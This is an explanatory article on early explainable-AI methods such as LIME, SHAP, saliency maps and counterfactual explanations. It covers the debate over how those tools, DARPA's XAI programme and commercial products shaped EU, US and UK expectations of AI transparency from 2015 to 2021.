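# How early AI explanation software shaped what regulators expect of AI transparency, 2015 to 2021

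## How the explanation tools worked

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of computer science that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to people. Its best-known methods date from the 2010s, when researchers, companies and public research institutes released software meant to show why a complex model had produced a particular result, such as a refused loan or a flagged X-ray. In the same years the European Union passed a data protection law that some lawyers read as granting a "right to explanation" of automated decisions, and then drafted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. British and American public bodies wrote guidance and standards. How far the software influenced what these officials asked for is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the tools compute.

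### Why complex models raised the question

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem of explaining AI to the 1970s, when programmers built "expert systems" from hand-written rules. The rules became so numerous that users could no longer follow them, and computer scientists began to study how such programs might explain their conclusions.

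Neural networks were even harder to explain, because nobody writes their rules. A neural network is a web of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until the output fits the examples. Even a small network is hard to inspect. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from only three facts about each student. Networks in commercial use have millions of weights or more.

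A black-box model is one too complex for a person to follow from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS if the vendor published it. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure rather than explanation software, which addresses complexity.

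Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people want interpretable models when accuracy on test data fails to capture what they care about. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive. Accuracy figures would not have exposed the mistake, but a readable account of the model might have.

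### Reading the model, or explaining it afterwards

One response is to build an inherently interpretable model, simple enough for a person to read its reasoning directly. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On the county's data, these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Another of her examples is a five-line scorecard that adds a point each for two or more prior arrests and for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or over. A total of 2 means a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years.

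The other response leaves the black box as it is and uses a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Lipton expresses the difference as two questions: "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?" Policy writers sometimes call the two approaches ante hoc and post hoc explainability, and *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024) argues that policy often overlooks which of the two it requires.

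The weak point of any post-hoc method is faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the model computed. An explanation can predict a model's answers correctly and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the American data, so a second model, built to explain the first, could imitate it quite well with a rule about race. A defendant would then read, wrongly, that race had decided the case.

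Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should drop post-hoc explanation and use readable models, which she says are usually just as accurate on data made up of meaningful facts. Others doubted that this was always possible. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Lipton adds that even simple kinds of model can become hard to read as they grow, so that a linear formula with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network. The disagreement is about how much accuracy a readable model loses in a given field. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, had already accepted any such loss. It trained its models with logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of facts, and gave interpretability as a reason.

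The distinction between global and local explanations also recurs in the official documents. A global explanation describes how a model works as a whole, while a local explanation accounts for a single output. The four methods below are all post-hoc and mostly local.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it on the assumption that a model with very complex overall behaviour may still behave simply near a single case (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs no access to the model's internals, because it only sends inputs and records the outputs.

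A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate the chance that an application will be refused. For an applicant with a low income and a past loan default, the model estimates a 70% chance. LIME works out how much each fact contributed to that estimate as follows.

1. It alters the input. LIME first restates the case in parts a person can recognise: words for a text, patches of similar pixels for a photograph, and here the two facts, each of which is either on or off. It then makes variants by switching parts off at random.
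2. It queries the model with every variant. Suppose the model returns 20% with both facts off, 50% with only the low income on, 60% with only the default on, and 70% with both.
3. It weights the variants by closeness to the real case. Say the original counts in full, a variant with one fact off counts half, and the variant with both off counts a quarter.
4. It fits a simple model to the weighted answers, usually a sum with a fixed amount for each fact.
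5. It reads off the amounts. Here they come to about 17 percentage points for the low income and 27 for the default.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the black box, *x* the case, *G* a family of simple models and *g* one member of it. The term Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. In practice it forbids explanations with more than a set number of features, so that the reader gets six or ten words and not six thousand. The term 𝓛 measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the case:

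$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Each *z* is a variant in the model's own format, and *z′* is the same variant written as a row of on/off values. The closeness weight, π, shrinks exponentially with the variant's distance from the case.

The fitted sum rarely matches the model exactly. In the loan example, it starts at about 29% and reaches 72%, while the model gives 70%. No pair of fixed amounts could reproduce all four answers, because the default adds 40 points to a blank application but only 20 to one that already shows a low income. The amounts also depend on the choice of neighbourhood. If the closeness weights fell to a tenth and a hundredth instead of a half and a quarter, LIME would report roughly 12 and 22 points. Both pairs of numbers are valid descriptions of the model's behaviour around the same applicant, the original pair over a wider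 area and the new pair over a narrower one.

Ribeiro and his co-authors tested LIME's faithfulness on models that were already readable, so they knew which features each one used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. The researchers also applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist. The classifier was right on 94% of its test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. Its accuracy dropped to 57.3% on ordinary web pages about the two subjects.

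"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, also reports an experiment with a classifier deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood on snow. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before they saw LIME's explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that LIME can help trained people catch a planted flaw, but the experiment did not test whether it helps people such as loan applicants understand a working model.

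Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits of their method. The readable parts of an input may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no single patch of the picture accounts for the label. A straight-line fit also may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. They suggested estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

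### SHAP

LIME leaves its user to choose the weights and the neighbourhood. Lundberg and Lee wanted principles to determine the explanation, so they used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the facts about a case as the players and the prediction as the proceeds. Like LIME, it produces a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a share of the responsibility for one output.

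The share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's expected prediction given only the values of the features in *S*. The bracket is the change in the prediction from adding feature *i* to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, so the formula averages this change over every order in which the features could be revealed.

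Two facts can be put in only two orders. With no facts about the applicant, the lender's model starts at a 20% chance of refusal.

| Order in which the facts arrive | Added by low income | Added by past default |
|---|---|---|
| Income first: 20% → 50% → 70% | 30 points | 20 points |
| Default first: 20% → 60% → 70% | 10 points | 40 points |
| Average | 20 points | 30 points |

The low income gets 20 points and the default gets 30, which together make up the whole rise from 20% to 70%. Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that give each feature an additive share, only this formula meets three conditions: the starting value and the shares always add up exactly to the model's output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes to rely on it as much or more.

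They also showed that LIME can produce the same numbers if it takes its weights from a formula in their paper. The formula forces the fitted sum to match the model exactly on the blank application and on the full one. Fitting the lender's four answers under that condition gives 20 and 30. The two methods therefore have the same basic structure but differ in how they settle the points that LIME leaves to judgement.

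The uniqueness proof settles how to divide the total but not what "not knowing" a fact should mean, and a trained model normally requires every input to be present. SHAP handles a missing fact by averaging over the values it might take. Software often simplifies this by assuming that the facts are independent of one another, which income and defaults clearly are not. It also has to take shortcuts because 30 facts already form more than a billion groups, too many to compute in full. The figure a bank sees is therefore usually an estimate of the Shapley value that relies on assumptions. Whether attributions of this kind are faithful enough to rely on was still in dispute when *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) appeared.

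### Saliency maps

The usual explanation for an image model's output was another image, such as a saliency map, which shades each pixel according to how strongly a small change to it would affect the model's score for a given label. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the simple case where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is more complicated, but close to any one image, a weighted sum plus a constant approximates its score. The weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. The map shows their absolute values, using the largest across the colour channels for each pixel of a colour image.

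A saliency map shows roughly which part of an image contains the evidence for a classification. Simonyan and his co-authors used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition and made errors on 46.4% of images, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had not trained their network on object positions. A map does not show how the network used the region it highlights. Rudin prints two maps of the same photograph, one for the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it shows a flute, and they look essentially the same.

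### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to change. Wachter and colleagues proposed it with the GDPR in mind and gave the example of a bank that refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. Such an explanation does not describe how the model works, which they considered an advantage because applicants need no technical knowledge to understand it and it reveals few trade secrets.

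To find one, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered case *x′* that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term pulls the model's answer towards the wanted result *y′*, and the second keeps the altered case close to the real one. The program raises λ until the answer is near enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and her co-authors divide the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies among the people in the data, then add up the results. This favours explanations that change only one or two facts.

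For the applicant with the low income and the default, the search might return the counterfactual "With no default on record and the same income, you would have received the loan." The 50% in the SHAP table is the model's estimate without information about the default, whereas the counterfactual gives the model's output if there had been no default. The counterfactual may be true but useless to the applicant, who cannot undo a default. Wachter and her co-authors recognised this problem and recommended giving several counterfactuals, so that the applicant might also learn that an income of £45,000 would have been enough despite the default.

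### What an applicant, a bank and an inspector learn

The four outputs are not equally useful to everyone who wants an explanation. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) note in *Explainability in AI Policies* that people want explanations for different purposes: the person affected wants to contest the decision or get a better one, the developer wants to find faults, and the auditor wants to judge whether the system is fit for use.

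SHAP shows the applicant that the default weighed more than the income, and LIME shows much the same with less exact figures. Either would alert someone whose default record is wrong. Neither shows how much more income would have been enough, and 20 points "for low income" is easily misread as a promise that a higher income would take 20 points off. The counterfactual gives the income that would have been enough but leaves out almost everything else, including any other fact that counted against the applicant. A saliency map is of little use to someone who filled in a form. It suits images such as medical scans, where a doctor can check whether the shaded area is the diseased one.

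The bank gets the most from attributions, because its staff can compare thousands of them and test a suspicion by changing the model. They would notice a pattern like the newsgroup headers, such as a clerical code outweighing income. Counterfactuals also suit the bank, because it can give them to customers without showing how its model works.

An inspector wants to know whether a model treats people lawfully in general, and explanations of single decisions are a slow way to find out. Such explanations can sometimes prove a fault. On the law school data, the counterfactuals for Black students kept changing their race, a clear sign that the network used it. Wachter and her co-authors warn that the absence of such a result proves nothing, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. They think large-scale statistics are better suited to detecting systematic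 bias. Rudin's short rule list is itself the model, so an inspector could simply read it. An inspector given a post-hoc explanation must also check whether it is faithful to the model, and the bank that supplied it is usually the party under inspection.

### Laws and documents, by date

- 27 April 2016: the EU institutions signed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applied from 25 May 2018, according to EU Monitor.
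- 2018: the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*.
- 2019: the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.
- 2020: the Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*.
- April 2021: the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk AI systems, meaning those in listed sensitive areas or in regulated products.
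- 2024: the European Parliament endorsed the Act on 13 March and the Council, which represents the member states, on 21 May. European Sources Online dates its publication to 12 July.
- June 2026: Parliament and Council amended the Act. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring of individuals, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products on 2 August 2028, as set out in Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

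## Four accounts of how the tools and the rules are connected

Explanation software and official interest in explanation grew over the same few years, which could mean that one caused the other or that the timing was a coincidence. Writers disagree about where official expectations came from. An expectation here is any explanation that, according to an official document, makers or users of AI should be able to give. One account is that officials followed the software. Another is that the law came first and the software was developed in response. A third is that officials deliberately asked for something other than a tool's output, and a fourth is that tools and rules shaped each other. Most writers argue for only one step of an account and leave the reader to infer the rest.

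### The tools led

LIME and SHAP let a developer explain a model without simplifying or disclosing it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) write in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that several researchers proposed such methods for legal compliance because of this convenience. The methods would also appeal to officials who want accountability without banning neural networks. On this account, officials wrote "explainable" into their documents because they believed that a product could already meet the demand.

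Witzel and colleagues come close to making the causal claim. They ask whether policy makers "take their cues from the developers rather than the other way around", and whether officials demand so little explanation of generative AI, which produces text and images, because it seems unachievable. The same reasoning in reverse gives the account its mechanism, with officials asking for explanation where software makes it look achievable. They also expect regulators who lose touch with the research to fall back on familiar methods, and so to tolerate black boxes because these are "easy, common and well-accepted".

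But they put the point about cues as a question, and their evidence is about how vague the policies are rather than where officials got their ideas. They also have a commercial interest, because all three run PolyML, a Canadian company, and their paper promotes a rival technique called Fiins, which picks out the few most important features before anyone builds a model.

Rudin argued in 2018 that readable models are usually as accurate as black boxes. If she is right, a rule that settles for post-hoc explanation gives up readability, usually without any gain in accuracy. But this argument is about models, and an official could make that mistake without ever having seen explanation software.

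Bordt and colleagues at the University of Tübingen add another premise, about whether the software could have done what officials wanted.

They separate cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer looking for faults in a model wants the explanation to be as informative as possible, and so does a company building a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. A bank that has refused a loan does not want this, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal. The bank also produces the explanation, and it gains most from one that nobody can challenge. Legal debates mostly concern cases like the bank's, while many machine learning papers implicitly assume cooperation.

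The bank could choose among explanations without faking any, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision and reasonable methods disagree. In experiments on small public datasets, Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's result for one person. A version of SHAP gave a large role to the first of 12 features, whereas DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, ranked the ninth highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals.

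The bank can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. A linear model and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) agreed on 94% of their predictions in a diabetes dataset, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction for the same person differently depending on which model had made it. SHAP's explanation also depends on the reference group it compares the person with. In an invented example with two groups, switching from the person's own group to the whole population moved nearly all the responsibility for the prediction from one feature to another.

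The most damaging result for SHAP came from a breast cancer dataset. SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels, which could not have learned anything useful about cancer.

A practitioner might object that the four methods measure different properties of a model, so they shouldn't be expected to agree. Bordt and his co-authors accept this and reply that it is their point, because there is no principled reason to make the bank report one property rather than another.

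An outside examiner does not solve the problem either. To check that the explanations match the model at all, she must be able to run cases through it. Once she can do that, she learns more by testing the model directly than by studying its explanations, for instance by comparing its decisions about different groups of people on data she has chosen. Even with the source code and training data, she would have no correct explanation to compare with the bank's.

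These experiments show what a bank could do, but they are not evidence that any bank has done it. They also appeared in June 2022, more than a year after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the proposal's drafters cannot have read them. The argument is that the aims lawmakers attach to explanation, such as trust and the ability to contest a decision, presuppose that the explanation is true. It does not depend on where lawmakers got their ideas. To conclude that the tools shaped the rules, one must add the claim that lawmakers learned from the software to believe that explanations are true.

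### The law led

Duties to give reasons are much older than LIME. In the United States, rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), these requirements from the 1970s still drive how certain industries use explanation tools. This causal claim is plausible, since American lenders needed to turn scores into reasons long before SHAP existed, but it covers only those industries.

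Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, make a similar claim about newer laws, which they say have prompted companies to market "half-baked" explanation products. They mention this in passing and describe the market of the early 2020s, when both the laws and the tools were already well under way.

The people who designed the tools provide better evidence for the earlier years. Wachter and her co-authors, for example, had the GDPR in mind. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) observe that researchers have continually cited the "right to explanation" to justify their designs, although lawyers dispute whether the right exists, which suggests that even a disputed right can create demand.

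The legal scholars mostly argue that the law has content of its own, which no software defines. As Gyevnar and colleagues report, Casey, Farhangi and Vogl (2019) argued that the substance of the right to explanation lies in audits of algorithms and in the GDPR's duty to design systems with data protection in mind, and they cited European data protection authorities. Edwards and Veale (2017) warned of an "illusion of a legal right", because a firm might go on making poor automated decisions as long as it gave some explanation, whether or not the person could use it to challenge the outcome. They preferred a right to better decisions, which firms could honour by assessing a system's impact on people's data rights. Both arguments are consistent with a history in which the law led, and equally with one in which lawyers and programmers had little to do with each other.

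The field's military origins don't fit this account easily. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, surveyed more than 16,000 publications and found that the vocabulary of "explainability" grew suddenly from 2016. They link this growth to the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, which they say began in 2015 (Nannini and colleagues date its announcement to 2016). DARPA wanted people to be able to understand and trust deep learning systems in critical uses, particularly military ones. Researchers named the GDPR as a major motive from 2017. Demand from public bodies did come early, but it came from a defence agency with a research budget before data protection lawyers had much influence on the field.

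### Officials asked for something else

Both histories assume that the official documents ask for what the software produces, but some readers of the European texts doubt this. They think officials understood that no program could reveal why a complex model made a decision, and so asked for documentation, output that the organisation using the system could interpret, and human oversight.

Gyevnar and colleagues offer a theoretical account, describing a "transparency gap" between computer scientists, who treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself, and lawmakers, who treat it as a means to ends such as accountability. The purpose affects what information is needed. A trustworthy system gives its user good reason to accept the output, whereas an accountable one lets people work out who is to blame when the output is wrong. For assigning blame, a record of who built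 and tested the system may be more useful than a SHAP chart. They draw a comparison with causation in law, where courts do not accept everything a scientist would call a cause, and lawyers do not regard this as an error. It would therefore be a mistake to read the AI Act's broad demands for transparency as engineering instructions.

This theory only partly supports the account, because it could be true even if officials knew nothing about the limits of LIME or SHAP. They could have wanted something different simply because they were lawyers.

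The text of the draft AI Act gives this account some support. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the draft created no general duty to explain, even for high-risk systems. It called for technical documentation, logs and enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. American officials showed a similar preference. Nannini and colleagues note that the White House budget office's 2020 guidance on regulating AI proposed impact analysis, public consultation and risk assessments, rather than explanation methods, as the route to transparency.

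But a preference for paperwork does not prove that officials understood the tools, since they might ask for a manual and a log whether they had studied LIME's failings or had never heard of it. Chung and colleagues call the AI Act's silence on explainability "deafening" and suspect that it hides problems the legislators could not solve. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) reports that some policy documents contained "fundamental misunderstandings" about what explanation methods are and how they behave. Bordt and colleagues found that the Commission's expert group had treated "explainability" as a component of transparency and "explicability" as an ethical principle. The drafters do not seem to have had a settled view of the tools, although a committee can write muddled prose about a subject that some of its members understand well.

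### Each fed the other

Sociologists of technology have a model in which neither side has to come first, the promise-requirement cycle. It derives from Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, whose central claim is that promises about a technology turn into requirements. The work belongs to a field known as the sociology of expectations, where "expectation" means a claim about what a technology will be able to do. "Promise" is the clearer word for that. The cycle runs roughly like this:

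1. Somebody promises that a technology will be able to do a certain thing.
2. The promise wins attention and money. People do not treat it as a forecast to check later, but as a reason to act now.
3. Researchers and funders put it on their agendas.
4. Delivering what the promise described becomes a requirement, and falling short of it counts as failure.

The requirement then justifies new promises. Van Lente traced this process in a research project at the company AKZO, where promises shaped the project's agenda and protected it, in the rise of membrane technology, and in the worldwide race to build high-definition television. His later chapter, "Forceful Futures" (van Lente, 2000), is subtitled "From Promise to Requirement".

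In the case of explanation software, researchers would have promised models that were both accurate and explainable. DARPA's funding would have turned that promise into a research field, and officials who heard of the field would have written explainability into their principles. Researchers would then have cited those principles to justify the next tool. No step requires bad faith. The model implies that evidence of the tools' flaws should do little to reduce demand, because demand depends on the promise rather than their performance.

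Theoretical results show that some popular explanation methods may do no better than a random guess at identifying which inputs influenced a model. Berkouk and colleagues, who published their analysis through the research lab of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, found that these results seem to have had little effect on the field, which kept producing new methods. They argue that external demands, including legal ones, shaped the research, and that the research in turn settles what people regard as a good explanation before regulators formally write their rules. Businesses are among those who influence this process.

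Berkouk and his co-authors go further and hypothesize that the field absorbs criticism of AI so that the builders of the models can carry on, even if its researchers don't intend this. Nearly 60% of the 100 most cited authors on explainable AI had published nothing on deep learning before they entered the field, and only 10 of the 100 most cited authors in AI appear in the survey. Literature reviews are at least five times as common as in comparable areas of computer science, and seem to serve mainly to orient outsiders, including regulators. Counting publications cannot confirm the hypothesis, because publications record the motives researchers stated but not what officials read.

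Nannini and colleagues reviewed policy communications, reports, regulations and standards from the websites of government and standards bodies in the EU, the US and the UK, from 2018 onwards, using the latest version of each. They identified the themes that the documents shared and compared these with research on algorithms, human-computer interaction and ethics. They found that policies often rest on "coarse notions" of explanation. Many documents call for explainability without specifying who needs the explanation, what kind they need or what it is for. NIST, the American standards agency, published two careful, detailed reports in 2021, but little from them appears in its own 2023 risk framework.

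Nannini and his co-authors offer two possible reasons for the coarseness. Officials mainly wanted a tool for managing risk, and researchers themselves had not agreed on what a valid explanation is. If the second reason is right, it is harder to accuse officials of ignorance, because they had no consensus to follow. Some of the documents in the comparison also predate research used to judge them.

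We would expect vague wording from officials who trusted the software to fill in the details, and it counts against the idea that they generally knew its limits. But the wording would look much the same if they had taken the word "explainable" from other policy documents. The review cannot settle which happened, because it left the influence of industry associations, civil society groups and academic experts to future research. It mentions mutual influence only as a recommendation. The promise-requirement cycle is easy to fit to almost any sequence of events, so it explains little until someone can identify a particular promise and the official who acted on it.

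### Where the accounts part

| | Tools led | Law led | Officials asked for something else | Each fed the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came first? | The software | Duties to give reasons | The order matters little | Neither, since they alternated |
| Did demonstrations change what officials wrote? | Yes | No, only how firms complied | No | Yes, and the rules then changed the tools |
| Did officials know the limits? | No | Leaves this open | Yes | Perhaps, but it made little difference |
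| Do the final rules need the tools? | Officials assumed so | They need reasons, from whatever source | No | They keep up the demand for them |

Dates are the easiest evidence to check, but they settle only part of the question, because the answer depends on which rule or document is dated. American lenders' duty to give reasons is decades older than any of the tools. The GDPR is a year older than SHAP, so SHAP cannot have shaped its text, though it could have shaped the guidance that followed or the AI Act.

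Showing that a demonstration changed what officials wrote would require more specific evidence, such as a document that names a tool, a draft that changed after officials saw a tool demonstrated, or a final text that repeats part of a company's consultation reply.

An official writing in 2020 could have known about the two limits that LIME's inventors had named, but not about the Tübingen experiments. Only the documents can show whether officials took the published limits into account.

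Whether the final rules require the tools is partly a legal question. Bordt and colleagues, writing while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, argued that if the Act required explanation in a strong sense, firms could not use black boxes for high-risk purposes, because post-hoc methods were the only way to explain them and were unsuitable. If it required only transparency, other methods might work better. Under either reading, a firm would not need LIME or SHAP. Chung and colleagues nevertheless expect companies, unsure what regulators and courts will accept, to spend heavily on explainable AI whether or not it makes their systems safer or more accurate.

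## What companies and institutes demonstrated, 2015 to 2021

The earliest demonstrations predate the GDPR, which vendors later cited to sell explanation software. Researchers in Berlin published their method in July 2015, and the LIME paper followed in February 2016, two months before the EU institutions signed the GDPR. Both groups wanted people to be able to check whether a model had good grounds for its answers.

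### Catching models that cheat

The Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), a public research institute in Berlin, developed layer-wise relevance propagation with partners including the Technical University of Berlin. The method passes a network's score for a label backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share of it. These shares appear as a heatmap over the photograph. In 2015, the inventors made the fairly modest claim that an expert could use the heatmap to check a classification and decide where to look more closely.

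In 2019, researchers from the same institutions reported their best-known finding. They examined an older type of image classifier that recognised horses in a standard public photo collection about as well as a deep neural network did. The heatmaps showed that it often relied on a photographer's copyright notice in the corner of the picture, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the notice, and it labelled a car as a horse when they pasted the notice onto the car's picture. They called such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from its questioner's body language.

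Nobody had planted this flaw. The researchers also confirmed it by editing the pictures and running the classifier again, so the finding does not depend on the heatmaps being faithful. They cautioned that their software could sort thousands of heatmaps into groups, but a person still had to judge whether a group showed cheating or a sensible strategy. They meant the result as a warning about impressive accuracy figures, and it does not show that a model with a heatmap is safe to use.

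For the husky and wolf experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues created a flawed classifier. They trained it on only 20 photographs and checked on 60 more that it used snow to identify wolves. Each of the graduate students then saw ten of its answers, including two mistakes, a husky on snow and a wolf without any. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

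The number of students who trusted the classifier fell sharply, from 10 to 3, but no comparison group took a second look at the pictures without explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking twice. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier, so we can't tell whether LIME would have made students suspicious of a good model too. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small.

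Their other experiments used people without machine learning expertise, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In one, users compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers with a version trained after the researchers had removed many such clues. The cleaned version was less accurate on newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but more accurate on ordinary web pages, at 69.0%. Users saw explanations for at most six documents, with at most six words highlighted in each, and were good at picking the classifier that worked better on web pages. In another experiment, users deleted words they thought a classifier should ignore. They produced a much better classifier in three rounds that took just under 11 minutes in total.

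The participants had no decisions to contest, so these results support LIME as a tool for repairing models in what Bordt and colleagues call a cooperative setting.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and called for proposals on 10 August 2016, so histories of the field date it to either year. According to the call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the Department of Defense needed autonomous systems that its staff could understand and "appropriately trust". The explanations were meant for the system's users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a recommendation, or an operator deciding how to use an autonomous vehicle on future missions. The programme did not target people about whom a system makes decisions, such as a loan applicant.

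The programme's manager, David Gunning, presented the plan to prospective bidders the next day. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), showed a user of current AI asking questions such as "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" They also showed the same user with the future system, thinking "I understand why" and "I know when to trust you". No such system existed, and Gunning was showing bidders what he wanted them to build.

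He also showed a chart that placed types of model by accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees were the opposite. He labelled the explainability scale "notional", meaning that nobody had measured it. Anyone who took the chart for data would have concluded that readable models are always less accurate. Rudin disputes this, and later reprinted the chart and called it fictional.

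Gunning expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at about $800,000 to $2 million a year each, or $26 million to $96 million over the planned four years, not counting the separate team working on the psychology of explanation. DARPA chose 11 development teams, and work began in May 2017. Daigle (2017) reported in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* that the team led by Charles River Analytics, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a contract worth close to $8 million. Gunning's upper estimate for one team over four years was also about $8 million.

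Within six months of the LIME paper's release, DARPA cited it in its call as a promising example of how to infer a readable model from a black box. DARPA added that none of the examples in the call "provides a complete solution".

The agency also planned to test whether explanations helped users. Gunning and Aha argued in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), written halfway through the program, that no automatic score could replace experiments with people. Users would perform a task with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a conventional system that could not explain itself. Evaluators at the Naval Research Laboratory would then check whether users performed better, could predict what the system would do, and trusted it only where they should.

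About 12,700 people had taken part in the teams' studies by the time the programme ended in 2021, some 10,800 of them unsupervised, through services such as Mechanical Turk. The psychology team could not build the computer model of explanation that DARPA had asked for and produced descriptive models instead. The evaluators dropped the plan to test every team's system on common problems because they thought it more useful to cover many kinds of task, but this made the methods hard to compare. The programme's managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits all users and that researchers still lacked established ways to measure whether an explanation works. They also found some evidence that training a system to explain itself can make it more accurate, contrary to the trade-off in the 2016 chart.

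Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on the Charles River project, reported as their first lesson that explanations "need to be highly tailored to their scenario". DARPA slides shown in July 2021 at the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, describe a system from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare for spotting a collapsed lung in medical images. The system explained each answer by showing similar images from its training data. Radiologists who used it were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition, so they had learned to anticipate the software but not necessarily to tell when it was right.

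### What the companies put on sale

On 19 September 2018, IBM (2018) announced a cloud service that it said "explains how AI makes decisions - as the decisions are being made". Dashboards would show customers which factors had pushed a decision one way or the other and how confident the system was in its recommendation. IBM promised explanations in "easy to understand terms" and less need for specialist staff. Vanian (2018) reported in *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence* that the company used a refused loan as its example.

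IBM released a broader platform, AI OpenScale, on 14 December. IBM argued that many businesses did not trust AI with their most important decisions and were unsure whether their models were biased, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM rolls out new platform to address bias in AI decision making* (2018). AIwire (2018) quoted IBM's promise to tell users how a recommendation came about "in everyday business terms".

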